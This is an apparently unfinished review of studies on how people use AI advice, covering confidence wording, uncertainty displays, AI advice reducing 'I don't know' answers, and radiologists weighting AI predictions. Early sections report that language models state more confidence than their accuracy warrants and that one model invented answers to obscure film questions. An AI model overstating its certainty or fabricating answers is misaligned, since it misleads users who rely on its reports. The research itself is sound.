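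When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. This suggests that much of the gap comes from how models word their answers, and that better wording could close part of it. But each reader saw a mixture of matching and mismatched wording, so nobody used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People might rely on such wording more as they learned that it was dependable, or they might stop noticing it.

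Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why models sound surer than their probabilities warrant. One is that developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The other is that a model that has already written an answer may go on to produce text that fits it. The title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) states a result that fits the second reason. Asking a model to give its confidence as a number does not reliably solve the problem. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes studies in which models' stated confidence was too high and seemed partly to imitate how people write about certainty.

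The three models are old, and newer ones may be better calibrated. But *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that poor calibration is still a general problem, particularly when models must decide whether to act or ask for help.

The wording of doubt matters too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but…" made people rely less on wrong answers. The impersonal "there is uncertainty, but…" worked less well, though it conveys much the same doubt.

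### Confidence for the whole answer or for its parts

A chatbot's answer to a medical question may contain ten claims, nine reliable and one a guess. A single confidence score for the whole answer can't show which claim is the guess. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed scores help. Their 192 participants answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on four of them. Participants could also open the links in the model's answers or search the web.

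One group saw no information about uncertainty, and a second saw one score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each. The fourth saw the text with individual words shaded according to how low a probability the model had assigned them.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Opened a link | Searched the web | Final answers correct |
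|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | no significant change | no significant change | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | no significant change | no significant change | 64.8% |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often, whereas a warning should reduce agreement if the model is wrong half the time. People may have agreed more because most words were unshaded, which made the answer as a whole look safe. The shading may also have marked the wrong thing, since a model can give a word a low probability simply because several others would have done as well.

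People checked outside sources less when they saw the diagram of arguments. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer's reliability without those sources. But people saved no measurable time, and their accuracy did not improve. The diagram gave them more of the model's own account of its uncertainty, which is a poor substitute for outside evidence when that account is unreliable.

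This experiment can't isolate the effect of detail, because the word scores came from the model's probabilities, the other scores came from asking the model, and the three displays looked nothing alike. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic, since each level of detail needs its own method. But a better measure of uncertainty might have changed the ranking. The researchers deliberately did not select answers by how good their scores were, and they suspect that overconfident scores are one reason accuracy did not rise.

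Explanations have had similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. Explanations then made them more confident, but their accuracy was 48.8%. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they would have done much better by copying it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely on the AI more, but a substantial part of the increase was in cases where the AI was wrong.

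Explaining why a machine is uncertain may not help either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of why an AI was uncertain with explanations of its verdict and with no explanation. People's confidence in their decisions and their reported reliance on the AI were about the same in all three groups. They were slightly more confident when the AI's certainty was high, so they noticed the level of certainty but got little from the reasons for it.

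### Telling people what the machine does badly

A designer can also describe a machine's weaknesses before anyone uses it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They asked 418 people in the UK with no special training to judge an AI's assessments of 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each photograph came with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a second score for how closely the image resembled the AI's training images, and a map of the areas that had influenced the result.

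One group saw no examples beforehand. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. A final group saw both and also learned that slightly blurring, rotating or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment of the same lesion. This is a serious weakness in a tool that people might use with a phone camera.

People who were warned about the weakness trusted the individual assessments more than those who saw no examples, at about 0.73 against 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. They may have taken the candour as a good sign. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees saw a low-confidence label as evidence that the makers were at least trying to be open. But the warned group had also received more information of every kind. Its trust did not differ significantly from that of people who saw both sorts of example without the warning, so the warning itself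 may have had little effect.

Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which assessments were right. Repetition helped Li and Steyvers's participants because they also received feedback.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they were told in the introduction. The set of 15 cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the AI's performance, and the introduction for about 3%. But much of that 31% may come from the way the gap is calculated. Someone who gives every assessment a trust rating of 70% is 5 points off if the AI is right on 75% of their cases and 20 points off if it is right on 50%, even if they noticed no difference in its performance. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases and the introduction accounted for similar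 shares of the variation, 6.4% and 5.4%.

### When stated confidence improves decisions

Even when a machine's stated confidence discriminates well between its right and wrong answers, it improves a decision only if the person has something better to do when the machine is unsure. Suppose a machine is right on 90% of the answers it is sure of and 60% of the rest, with equal numbers of each. Someone who copies it every time is right 75% of the time. Its stated confidence does not help a person who is right only half the time, because even its unsure answers are more accurate than theirs. A person who is right 70% of the time can follow the machine when it is sure and use their own answer when it is not, which makes them right 80% of the time.

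When the machine reports low confidence, people who can look up the answer or ask a colleague may do better than the machine, even if they could not without that help. A display that discourages checking can therefore remove much of the benefit of showing uncertainty.

This explains why, in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, better-matched wording improved readers' estimates but not their answers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also gave their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the two differed, readers were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. The wording helped readers tell somewhat better which answers were doubtful, but they had no better answers to replace them with.

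Seeing a model's confidence did help people in a task they knew something about. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, asked 112 people to judge from short profiles whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year. The model was right on 75% of the profiles, and people were about as good without help. In the main trials, those who saw only the model's prediction did not significantly beat 75%, but those who also saw its confidence did. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further, though it helped people understand the model. Participants had first practised on 12 profiles with the true answers, so they had some basis for judging the model's confidence.

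Most of the improvement came from cases in which the person was unsure and the model was confident. When the person was confident and the model was not, the model's advice changed almost nothing. People's own confidence also affected their reported reliance about three times as much as the model's confidence did (7.8% against 2.4%). These figures are rough because each group had only about 28 people, and the groups that received the most information already performed better before they saw any advice. Still, the pattern is consistent with people using stated confidence mainly to settle their own doubts.

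An older experiment shows that judging confidence information by its effect on a single kind of error can be misleading. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss had 41 students look for enemy targets in simulated radar images, each visible for one second. An aid reported a possible target with 25%, 50% or 75% confidence, and these numbers were accurate. With clear images, students reported a target on 34% of trials at the lowest confidence, 52% at the middle level and 77% at the highest. Their false alarms also rose, from 26% of the images without a target at the lowest confidence to 63% at the highest, which Spain and Bliss describe as a drawback of showing confidence.

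Yet false alarms should rise when targets are more likely, because it then makes sense to report one on weaker evidence. Calculating total errors from the published averages shows that students were wrong on about 30% of trials when the aid put the chance of a target at 25% or 75%, and on 38% when it put the chance at 50%, which gave them no useful information. If they had always reported a target at 75% and never at 25%, they would have been wrong on only 25% of those trials. Instead, they reported targets at a rate close to the aid's percentage, as if that were the right way to follow it, and so lost part of the aid's benefit.

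Spain and Bliss also told half the students that the aid was an advanced system called the Super Contrast Detector, and the other half that it was an obsolete one called the Contrast Detector. The two performed identically, so a given level of stated confidence meant the same in both groups. Students relied more on the aid's reputation when they could see less for themselves. With clear images, the description made no significant difference. With poor ones, when the aid stated 75% confidence, students with the "advanced" aid reported a target on 85% of trials and those with the "obsolete" one on 74%.

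## Hard questions with wrong AI advice: what happens to a person's own doubt

In the experiments described so far, people nearly always had to give an answer, either their own or the machine's. Outside the laboratory, someone who trusts neither can often say that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how AI advice affects people's willingness to say this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

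### Six questions about films

Participants received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, because a language model trained largely on such text tends to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always invented one. The researchers counted "I don't know", a blank or random typing as withholding an answer, but counted a hedged guess such as "green?" as an answer.

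In Experiment 1a, half the participants could send each question to the live model. It failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in the later experiments the researchers stored three of its answers to each question and showed one at random. In Experiments 2, 3 and 4, half the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for withholding an answer.

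| Experiment | How advice appeared | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | Live, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310 people) | Stored, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | Stored, on request | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | Stored, on request | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | Stored, on request | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
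| 3, paid | Stored, on request | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | Stored, always shown | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | Stored, always shown | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Only Experiment 2 asked people to rate their confidence in their answers, from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, while paid participants averaged 37.7 and 73.5. People withheld more answers without AI, but that explains little of the gap. Even if everyone who withheld an answer had rated their confidence at zero, the unpaid average without AI would have been only about 36 for the remaining answers.

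*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) presents three results as though they came from one comparison: "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The first result comes from Experiment 1b, the second pools the unpaid groups of Experiments 2 to 4, and the third comes from the unpaid groups of Experiment 2 alone. In those last groups, people without AI withheld only 17% of answers, and Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for confidence ratings encouraged them to guess.

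Unpaid participants in Experiment 3 gave wrong answers to about 40% of the questions without AI and 88% with it. They also gave fewer right answers with AI, so the advice must have displaced some right answers as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. In Experiment 4, unpaid participants scored about as badly as if they had copied the advice every time. Copying would have scored between 6% and 11%, because one of the 18 stored answers was right (a green turtle) and another was partly right (white uniforms, but with the wrong trim).

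It made little difference whether people asked for the advice or saw it automatically. Experiments 3 and 4 were otherwise the same, and participants in the AI groups withheld almost equally few answers in both. The effect therefore doesn't depend on asking, as it might if people felt obliged to use an answer they had requested. But the unpaid participants in Experiment 3 asked for advice on an average of 5.3 of the six questions, so they saw nearly as much of it as people who had no choice.

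### How far money helped

Without payment, a wrong answer was penalized no more than "I don't know", so people had nothing to lose by repeating the AI's suggestion. The paid groups give a better test because their payment rule made answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right was better than even. In Experiment 3, paid participants lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

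Payment did not significantly change how often people withheld answers in Experiment 2, where the researchers explained it only at the start. In Experiment 3, where a reminder accompanied every question, payment raised withholding by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with AI. The increases in Experiment 4 were similar, though the one without AI was not significant.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of payment. They found no sign of this and concluded that advice and payment acted largely independently. That conclusion depends on measuring the change in percentage points. In Experiment 3, payment more than quadrupled withholding among people with AI, from 2% to 8%, but raised it by less than a third among people without AI. One could equally say that payment had a larger relative effect on people with AI, whose rate of withholding started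 near zero.

Payment also made people with AI more accurate in all three experiments. When they could choose whether to see the advice, paid participants asked for it less often. In Experiment 4, where they could not avoid seeing it, they must have overruled it more often. The researchers did not record whether people looked up answers elsewhere, so some of the improvement may have come from web searches.

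### A lower threshold, or more confidence?

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people accept a lower standard for knowing enough when a fluent answer is available. They draw on earlier work in which people give an answer only when their confidence passes some level, and raise that level when errors have worse consequences.

On this account, advice could also reduce withholding by raising a person's confidence above an unchanged threshold. Suppose someone answers whenever they are at least 20% sure. They think the turtle in the film *Momo* might be brown but are only 10% sure, so they withhold. The AI then says that the turtle is yellow with black patterns. They consider this 75% likely to be right, so they answer.

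In Experiment 2, confidence rose enough to explain why people withheld answers less often, even if the confidence they needed before answering didn't change. To show that this threshold fell, researchers would have to find people with AI giving answers at a level of confidence at which people without AI withhold them. Paid participants with AI were 73.5% confident on average, well above the 50% that made answering worthwhile. If they meant those ratings as probabilities, most of them were right to answer given what they believed, and their mistake was believing the AI.

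The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If advice lowers the threshold, reminding people of the consequences of a wrong answer should help. If it raises confidence, people need better evidence about which of the AI's answers to doubt. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trusted the AI, saw less downside in committing to an answer already in front of them, or stopped deliberating because the answer was fluent.

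### What wrong advice can and cannot show

The researchers used wrong advice so that nobody could explain the fall in withholding as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This argument is only partly convincing, because the participants did not know the advice was wrong. Someone whose chatbot had answered most of their factual questions correctly had some reason to believe it about films too. They had less reason to believe it about a minor visual detail, but they would have needed to know something about how language models learn to see why.

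The experiments measure how advice affects doubt, not how much AI usually helps. In July 2026 the researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed the question about which vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they were often right on the others. Under the payment rule, if an AI was right more than about 47% of the time, someone who copied it on every question would have done better than the average paid participant without AI in Experiment 3. With such an AI, a fall in "I don't know" answers could be an improvement. The experiments did not test whether people would withhold an answer as rarely with an AI that is usually right.

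People can be overconfident even when AI improves their performance. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes an experiment in which people with AI outscored an unaided group but still overestimated their scores. The AI users were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and a monetary incentive did not correct the overestimate.

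### Advice on planning an event

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied a task in which the advice was useful but incomplete. In their first study, 200 Americans wrote plans for four events, including a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Before each plan, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. They could then press a button to see a plan that ChatGPT had written in advance. The researchers had removed an important step from it.

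People asked for the advice on 81% of events. Those with less confidence in themselves and more in the AI were more likely to ask, as Lee and Moray's rule predicts. The two kinds of confidence had almost equal and opposite effects, so the rule's equal weighting fits well here.

After writing each plan, people rated their confidence again. Those who had asked for advice gained more confidence in the AI, and those who had declined it gained more confidence in themselves. Since people chose whether to ask, these changes might reflect differences between the people more than the effect of the advice.

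The second study gave participants no choice. Of the 300 participants, 146 received advice on the second and third events, and the other 154 received none. The advice raised confidence in the AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it also raised self-confidence, but the evidence is weak because average self-confidence after planning was the same in both groups.

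People's self-confidence after planning followed their self-confidence before it less closely with advice (a slope of 0.68) than without it (0.79). Someone who started one standard deviation below average therefore ended about 0.11 standard deviations higher with advice than without, and someone who started one above ended about 0.11 lower. On these figures, advice narrowed the differences in people's self-confidence without raising it overall. The effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042), and having seen advice made no difference to people's confidence before the fourth event, which everyone planned alone.

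The plans of people with advice covered 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for people without it. But of the three steps that the researchers had removed from the advice this time, people with advice included only 18% on average, while people who planned alone included 25%. ChatGPT scored the plans and may have favoured wording like its own, which would make the benefit of advice look larger. That bias would not explain why people with advice left out more of the removed steps. They seem to have taken the AI's list as nearly complete and thought less about what it lacked.

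### When the advice conflicts

Advice can also make people doubt themselves more. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School. After a short conversation with another player, each participant decided how much money to give that player. They then predicted how much the player had given them and rated their confidence. Next, the researchers showed each participant an estimate that they had set above or below the participant's own and labelled as an AI's. The participant then made a final prediction.

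People were less confident after seeing the conflicting estimate, and confidence fell most among those who rejected it and kept their original prediction. The experiment had no group without advice, so some of the fall might have come from thinking about the question again. In the second planning study, self-confidence declined slightly between the first event and the last whether or not people had seen advice.

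Doubt also helped some people decide when to listen to the advice. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among participants whose confidence was a poor match for their accuracy.

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) compared how the same people responded to advice that agreed with them and advice that contradicted them. In *What's the Difference?*, 81 people read eight descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence. A recorded voice, which participants took to be an AI's, then confirmed or contradicted their choice. People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials after a contradiction and 1.2% after a confirmation. Their confidence rose when the advice agreed with them and barely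 changed when it did not. It made no difference whether the voice sounded human or mechanical. The sample came mostly from the researchers' own networks.

### Why agreement and conflict have different effects

Both effects can follow from treating advice as evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a person believes that the AI is right 80% of the time and that its errors are unrelated to their own. The table shows how sure they should be of their final answer, given how sure they were at first.

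| Confidence before advice | Advice | Final answer | Confidence after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no preference) | Either answer | The AI's | 80% |
| 70% | Agrees | Their own | 90% |
| 70% | Disagrees | The AI's | 63% |
| 90% | Disagrees | Their own | 69% |

The person who rejects the advice loses 21 points of confidence, while the one who accepts it after a disagreement loses only 7. Confidence also fell more among people who rejected the conflicting estimate. They kept an answer that now had evidence against it, while those who moved towards the AI gained its support. Similarly, the simulated drone pilots described earlier lost confidence only when the robot disagreed and they kept their answer. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found that average confidence stayed flat after contradictions, but it may have fallen among people who kept their diagnosis and risen among some who changed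 it.

The film questions probably put many people in the position described in the table's first row. Marcoccia and colleagues find it striking that confidence rose, because advice that contradicts a person's tentative view normally lowers it. But wrong advice can't contradict a person's view if they don't have one. Participants who did know an answer may well have become less confident, but no one was asked for an answer before seeing the advice. Asking for one first would show whether confidence rises mainly among people who had no view.

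The studies also differed in that the film participants rated their confidence in their answers, while the planners rated their confidence in themselves. Someone can be sure of an answer because an AI supplied it, yet feel no more knowledgeable. This may be why the planning advice had so little effect on self-confidence.

Agreement should raise confidence as much as the table shows only if the person and the machine err independently. One film question was which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. A person might guess a boar because the stories are full of them, and the AI might give the same answer for much the same reason. Their agreement would be poor evidence, and the person would become surer of a wrong answer. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues call it false confirmation when a person and an AI agree on a wrong answer.

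Showing people disagreement between AIs is one way to preserve their doubt. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people made predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. High agreement among the AIs led people to rely on them too much, while a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. Wide disagreement confused people and made their reliance less appropriate.

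The AI in the film experiments had three conflicting stored answers about the pirate ship: a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. Each participant who received advice saw only one of them. Showing all three would have given people good reason to doubt each one. It might also have confused them, but they could still have answered "I don't know".

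## Radiologists reading X-rays with AI: why the pair often falls short of its better member

Agreement between a person and an AI means less when both rely on much the same evidence, as when a radiologist and an AI examine the same chest X-ray. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 professional radiologists the predictions of an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. On average, their diagnoses did not improve.

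### How the experiment worked

The radiologists read X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. For each patient, they moved a slider to show how likely they thought an abnormality was and said whether they would recommend treatment or a follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings: airspace opacity, in which something other than air clouds part of the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

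In half of the readings, the radiologists also saw the AI's probability for each abnormality. Separately, in half of the readings, they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image. A radiologist with the history therefore had information the AI lacked, such as whether the patient had a cough, which helps distinguish pneumonia from cancer.

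Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient only once. Another 33 read X-rays of the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read X-rays of 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. Results from these two smaller groups show how the AI changed the same radiologist's reading of the same X-ray.

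Many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai to estimate the probability of each finding, and counted a finding as present if the average was above 50%. "Accurate" here means agreeing with those specialists, who may sometimes be wrong. The specialists also saw the clinical history, which makes the standard harder for the AI to match. The main results held under several other versions of the standard.

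Simple distrust of the AI is a poor explanation for what followed. Participants had read about its record and seen its output on 50 example cases, and only 16% called it inaccurate in a survey at the end.

### Gains and losses that cancelled out

Seeing the AI's predictions brought the radiologists' probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's, but no closer to the specialists' verdicts. Seeing the clinical history brought them 4.0% closer to those verdicts. The AI also made the radiologists about 4% slower.

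On average, the AI made little difference because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. It helped when it gave a finding a very low probability, and when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when it gave a mid-range probability, and when the radiologist had already been confident that nothing was there. More evidence never lowers the average performance of someone who combines it correctly, so the losses mean that the radiologists were combining it incorrectly.

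### How to combine two opinions

The correct way to combine the two estimates is easiest to follow in odds, the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent. Suppose half of all patients have the finding. A radiologist's estimate of 60% equals odds of 1.5, and a machine's estimate of 80% equals odds of 4. If their evidence is independent, the odds multiply to 6, a chance of about 86%.

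Now suppose the machine has already taken account of everything the reader noticed. The reader's 60% then adds nothing, and the right answer stays at 80%. Multiplying the odds would count the same shadow on the X-ray twice. Most real pairs fall between these extremes.

Agarwal and colleagues used this standard to model what the radiologists did:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds before)

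The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is if the finding is present than if it is absent. A reader who combines the evidence correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and counts only what the AI adds to what the reader already knew. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. In that model, they also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. The researchers call the first error automation neglect and the second signal dependence neglect.

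The table applies these weights to two invented cases. In both, the machine has already used everything the radiologist noticed, so the machine's figure is the right answer. When the base rate isn't 50%, the calculation also has to divide by the base-rate odds, or it would count the base rate twice.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 60% | 50% |
| Machine alone (the right answer) | 80% | 30% |
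| Reader allows for the overlap but gives the machine too little weight | 66% | 45% |
| Reader gives full weight but ignores the overlap | 86% | 79% |
| Reader makes both errors | 67% | 59% |

A radiologist who gives the AI's prediction too little weight, but makes no other error, still moves towards the right answer, though not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues prove that such a radiologist is never worse off for seeing the prediction.

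A reader who ignores the overlap can adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. In the second case, the machine's 30% is three times the base rate, so a reader who takes it alone counts it in favour of the finding and raises their estimate above 50%. But the reader already counted the suspicious shadow in reaching 50%. If the machine used the same shadow and still gave only 30%, something else in the image must count against the finding, and the reader should lower their estimate to 30%.

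The radiologists showed this pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their average estimate, although combining it correctly with their own reading would have lowered that estimate. In the model, they updated in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, which moved them about 4 percentage points further from the specialists' verdict. In another 25.1%, they updated in the right direction without going too far and ended 9.5 points closer. In the rest, they updated in the right direction but may have overshot, and ended about 3 points further away. Weighted by frequency, these changes almost exactly cancel.

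The two errors also partly offset each other, since giving the AI little weight limits the harm from counting evidence twice. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would move the radiologist in the first case from 67% toward the correct 80%, but it would move the one in the second case from 59% to as much as 79%, further from the correct 30%. Radiologists would need to learn when the AI's figure adds information they don't already have.

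This explanation is less certain than the average effect. The researchers could not observe what a radiologist saw in an X-ray, so they inferred it from the probabilities the radiologist reported without the AI. They also did not preregister this part of the analysis. But *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on AI recommendations, also found underweighting, which provides some independent support.

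The model also describes only the average radiologist, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones would. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found in the same data that radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the AI. This fits the view that appropriate reliance depends on calibrated self-confidence as well as calibrated trust.

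### Dividing the cases instead

Radiologists do not combine evidence correctly, so it may not make sense to show them the AI's prediction for every case they read. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used the AI's probability for each case to calculate whether the AI alone, the radiologist alone or the radiologist with the AI should decide it. For airspace opacity, if missing a finding is very harmful, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The AI should decide the other 49% alone.

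Nobody has tried this division in the experiment's setting, and it might change how radiologists read. If they knew the AI had passed a case to them, they could infer that it was hard. The researchers acknowledge this and leave it to later work.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) work out in theory how the best arrangement depends on how much the person's information overlaps with the machine's. When the two draw on mostly different information, the person benefits from the machine's advice even if they don't account for the small overlap. With moderate overlap, advice from a stronger machine helps, but advice from a weak one does harm, because counting the shared information twice outweighs the benefit of the new information. With high overlap, assistance is never the best choice, and the person should decide alone until the machine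 is good enough to decide alone instead.

In all three situations, the machine alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people keep making the same error. This conclusion depends heavily on the second condition, because a radiologist who learned to ask what the AI had already taken into account could remain useful for longer.

### Deciding, creating and who is better alone

The radiologists' result is fairly typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. On average, pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but worse than the better member by 0.23. Pairs therefore did not usually achieve complementary performance, which means doing better than both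 the person and the machine alone.

The average loss came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, where pairs fell short of the better member by 0.27. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, pairs beat the better member by 0.19. With only 34 effects, that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easy to divide, since a person can supply the idea and leave routine parts to the machine. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

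Which member was better alone mattered more. On average, the pair beat both members by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell 0.54 short of the machine when the machine was better. One experiment in the review shows both results, with the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task. People identified 81% of bird images correctly alone and 90% with the AI. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right only about 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by copying its answers.

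Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the machine. The bird result supports this. The AI got 27% of the images wrong and the pair only 10%, so people must have corrected the AI on at least 17% of all the images.

But part of the pattern comes from comparing the pair with its better member. A person who is better than the machine needs only a little help from it to beat both unaided scores, whereas a weaker person must first make up the whole gap to the machine. The AI raised accuracy more for the hotel reviews (14 points) than for the birds (9 points). Across the meta-analysis, people also gained more over their unaided performance where the machine was better (0.74) than where they were (0.46), but they still fell short of the better machines.

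A person and a machine can outperform the machine alone even when the machine is the stronger of the two. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), the language model GPT-4o answered 71% of problems correctly on its own, more than the average person, and people working with it did better still. People working with a much weaker model, which scored 39% alone, also improved greatly on their unaided results.

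### Later evidence, especially from medicine

The 2024 meta-analysis mostly covers machines that classify or predict. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract data. They covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review, and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, pairs fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the better member. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

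Pairs did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This agrees with the radiology calculation, though the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. The new analysis also suggests why the results for decisions and creative tasks had looked so different. AI alone outperformed people by much more on decisions than on creative tasks, so the difference may have come from who was better alone rather than from the kind of task.

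Doctors given a language model have sometimes improved a good deal and sometimes hardly at all. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which half of 50 physicians had a language model as well as their usual resources. Those physicians scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it gained only a small part of its advantage.

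Physicians gained more in the 2026 experiment reported in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, where they included the correct diagnosis among their first three in 65% of simulated consultations without AI and 75% with it. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, senior orthopaedic physicians improved from 59% to 83% after seeing an AI's suggestions, and less senior ones from 42% to 69%. The orthopaedic physicians were seeing the same cases for a second time, which may have helped, but the AI probably accounts for much of such large gains. Rare diseases also favour AI assistance, because a physician who has never seen a disease may still recognise it as the right answer when the AI names it.

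The form of the advice may also matter. In the radiology experiment in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a language model's ordinary answers raised physicians' accuracy by 5.0 points and its lists of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Pooling the available studies does little to settle the question yet. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies, but only two could be combined to estimate diagnostic accuracy. The result was compatible with anything from a large loss in accuracy to a very large gain. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always do better than the model did.

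None of these experiments followed doctors for long. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%.

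The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have started checking its findings less carefully. Each was also reading nearly twice as many scans a month, which could encourage either change. Patient mortality did not change, but it is a crude measure of how well radiologists use one tool. To distinguish learning from complacency, researchers would need to know how often the AI was correct, both in the findings radiologists accepted and in those they rejected.

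### Matching faces with a better machine

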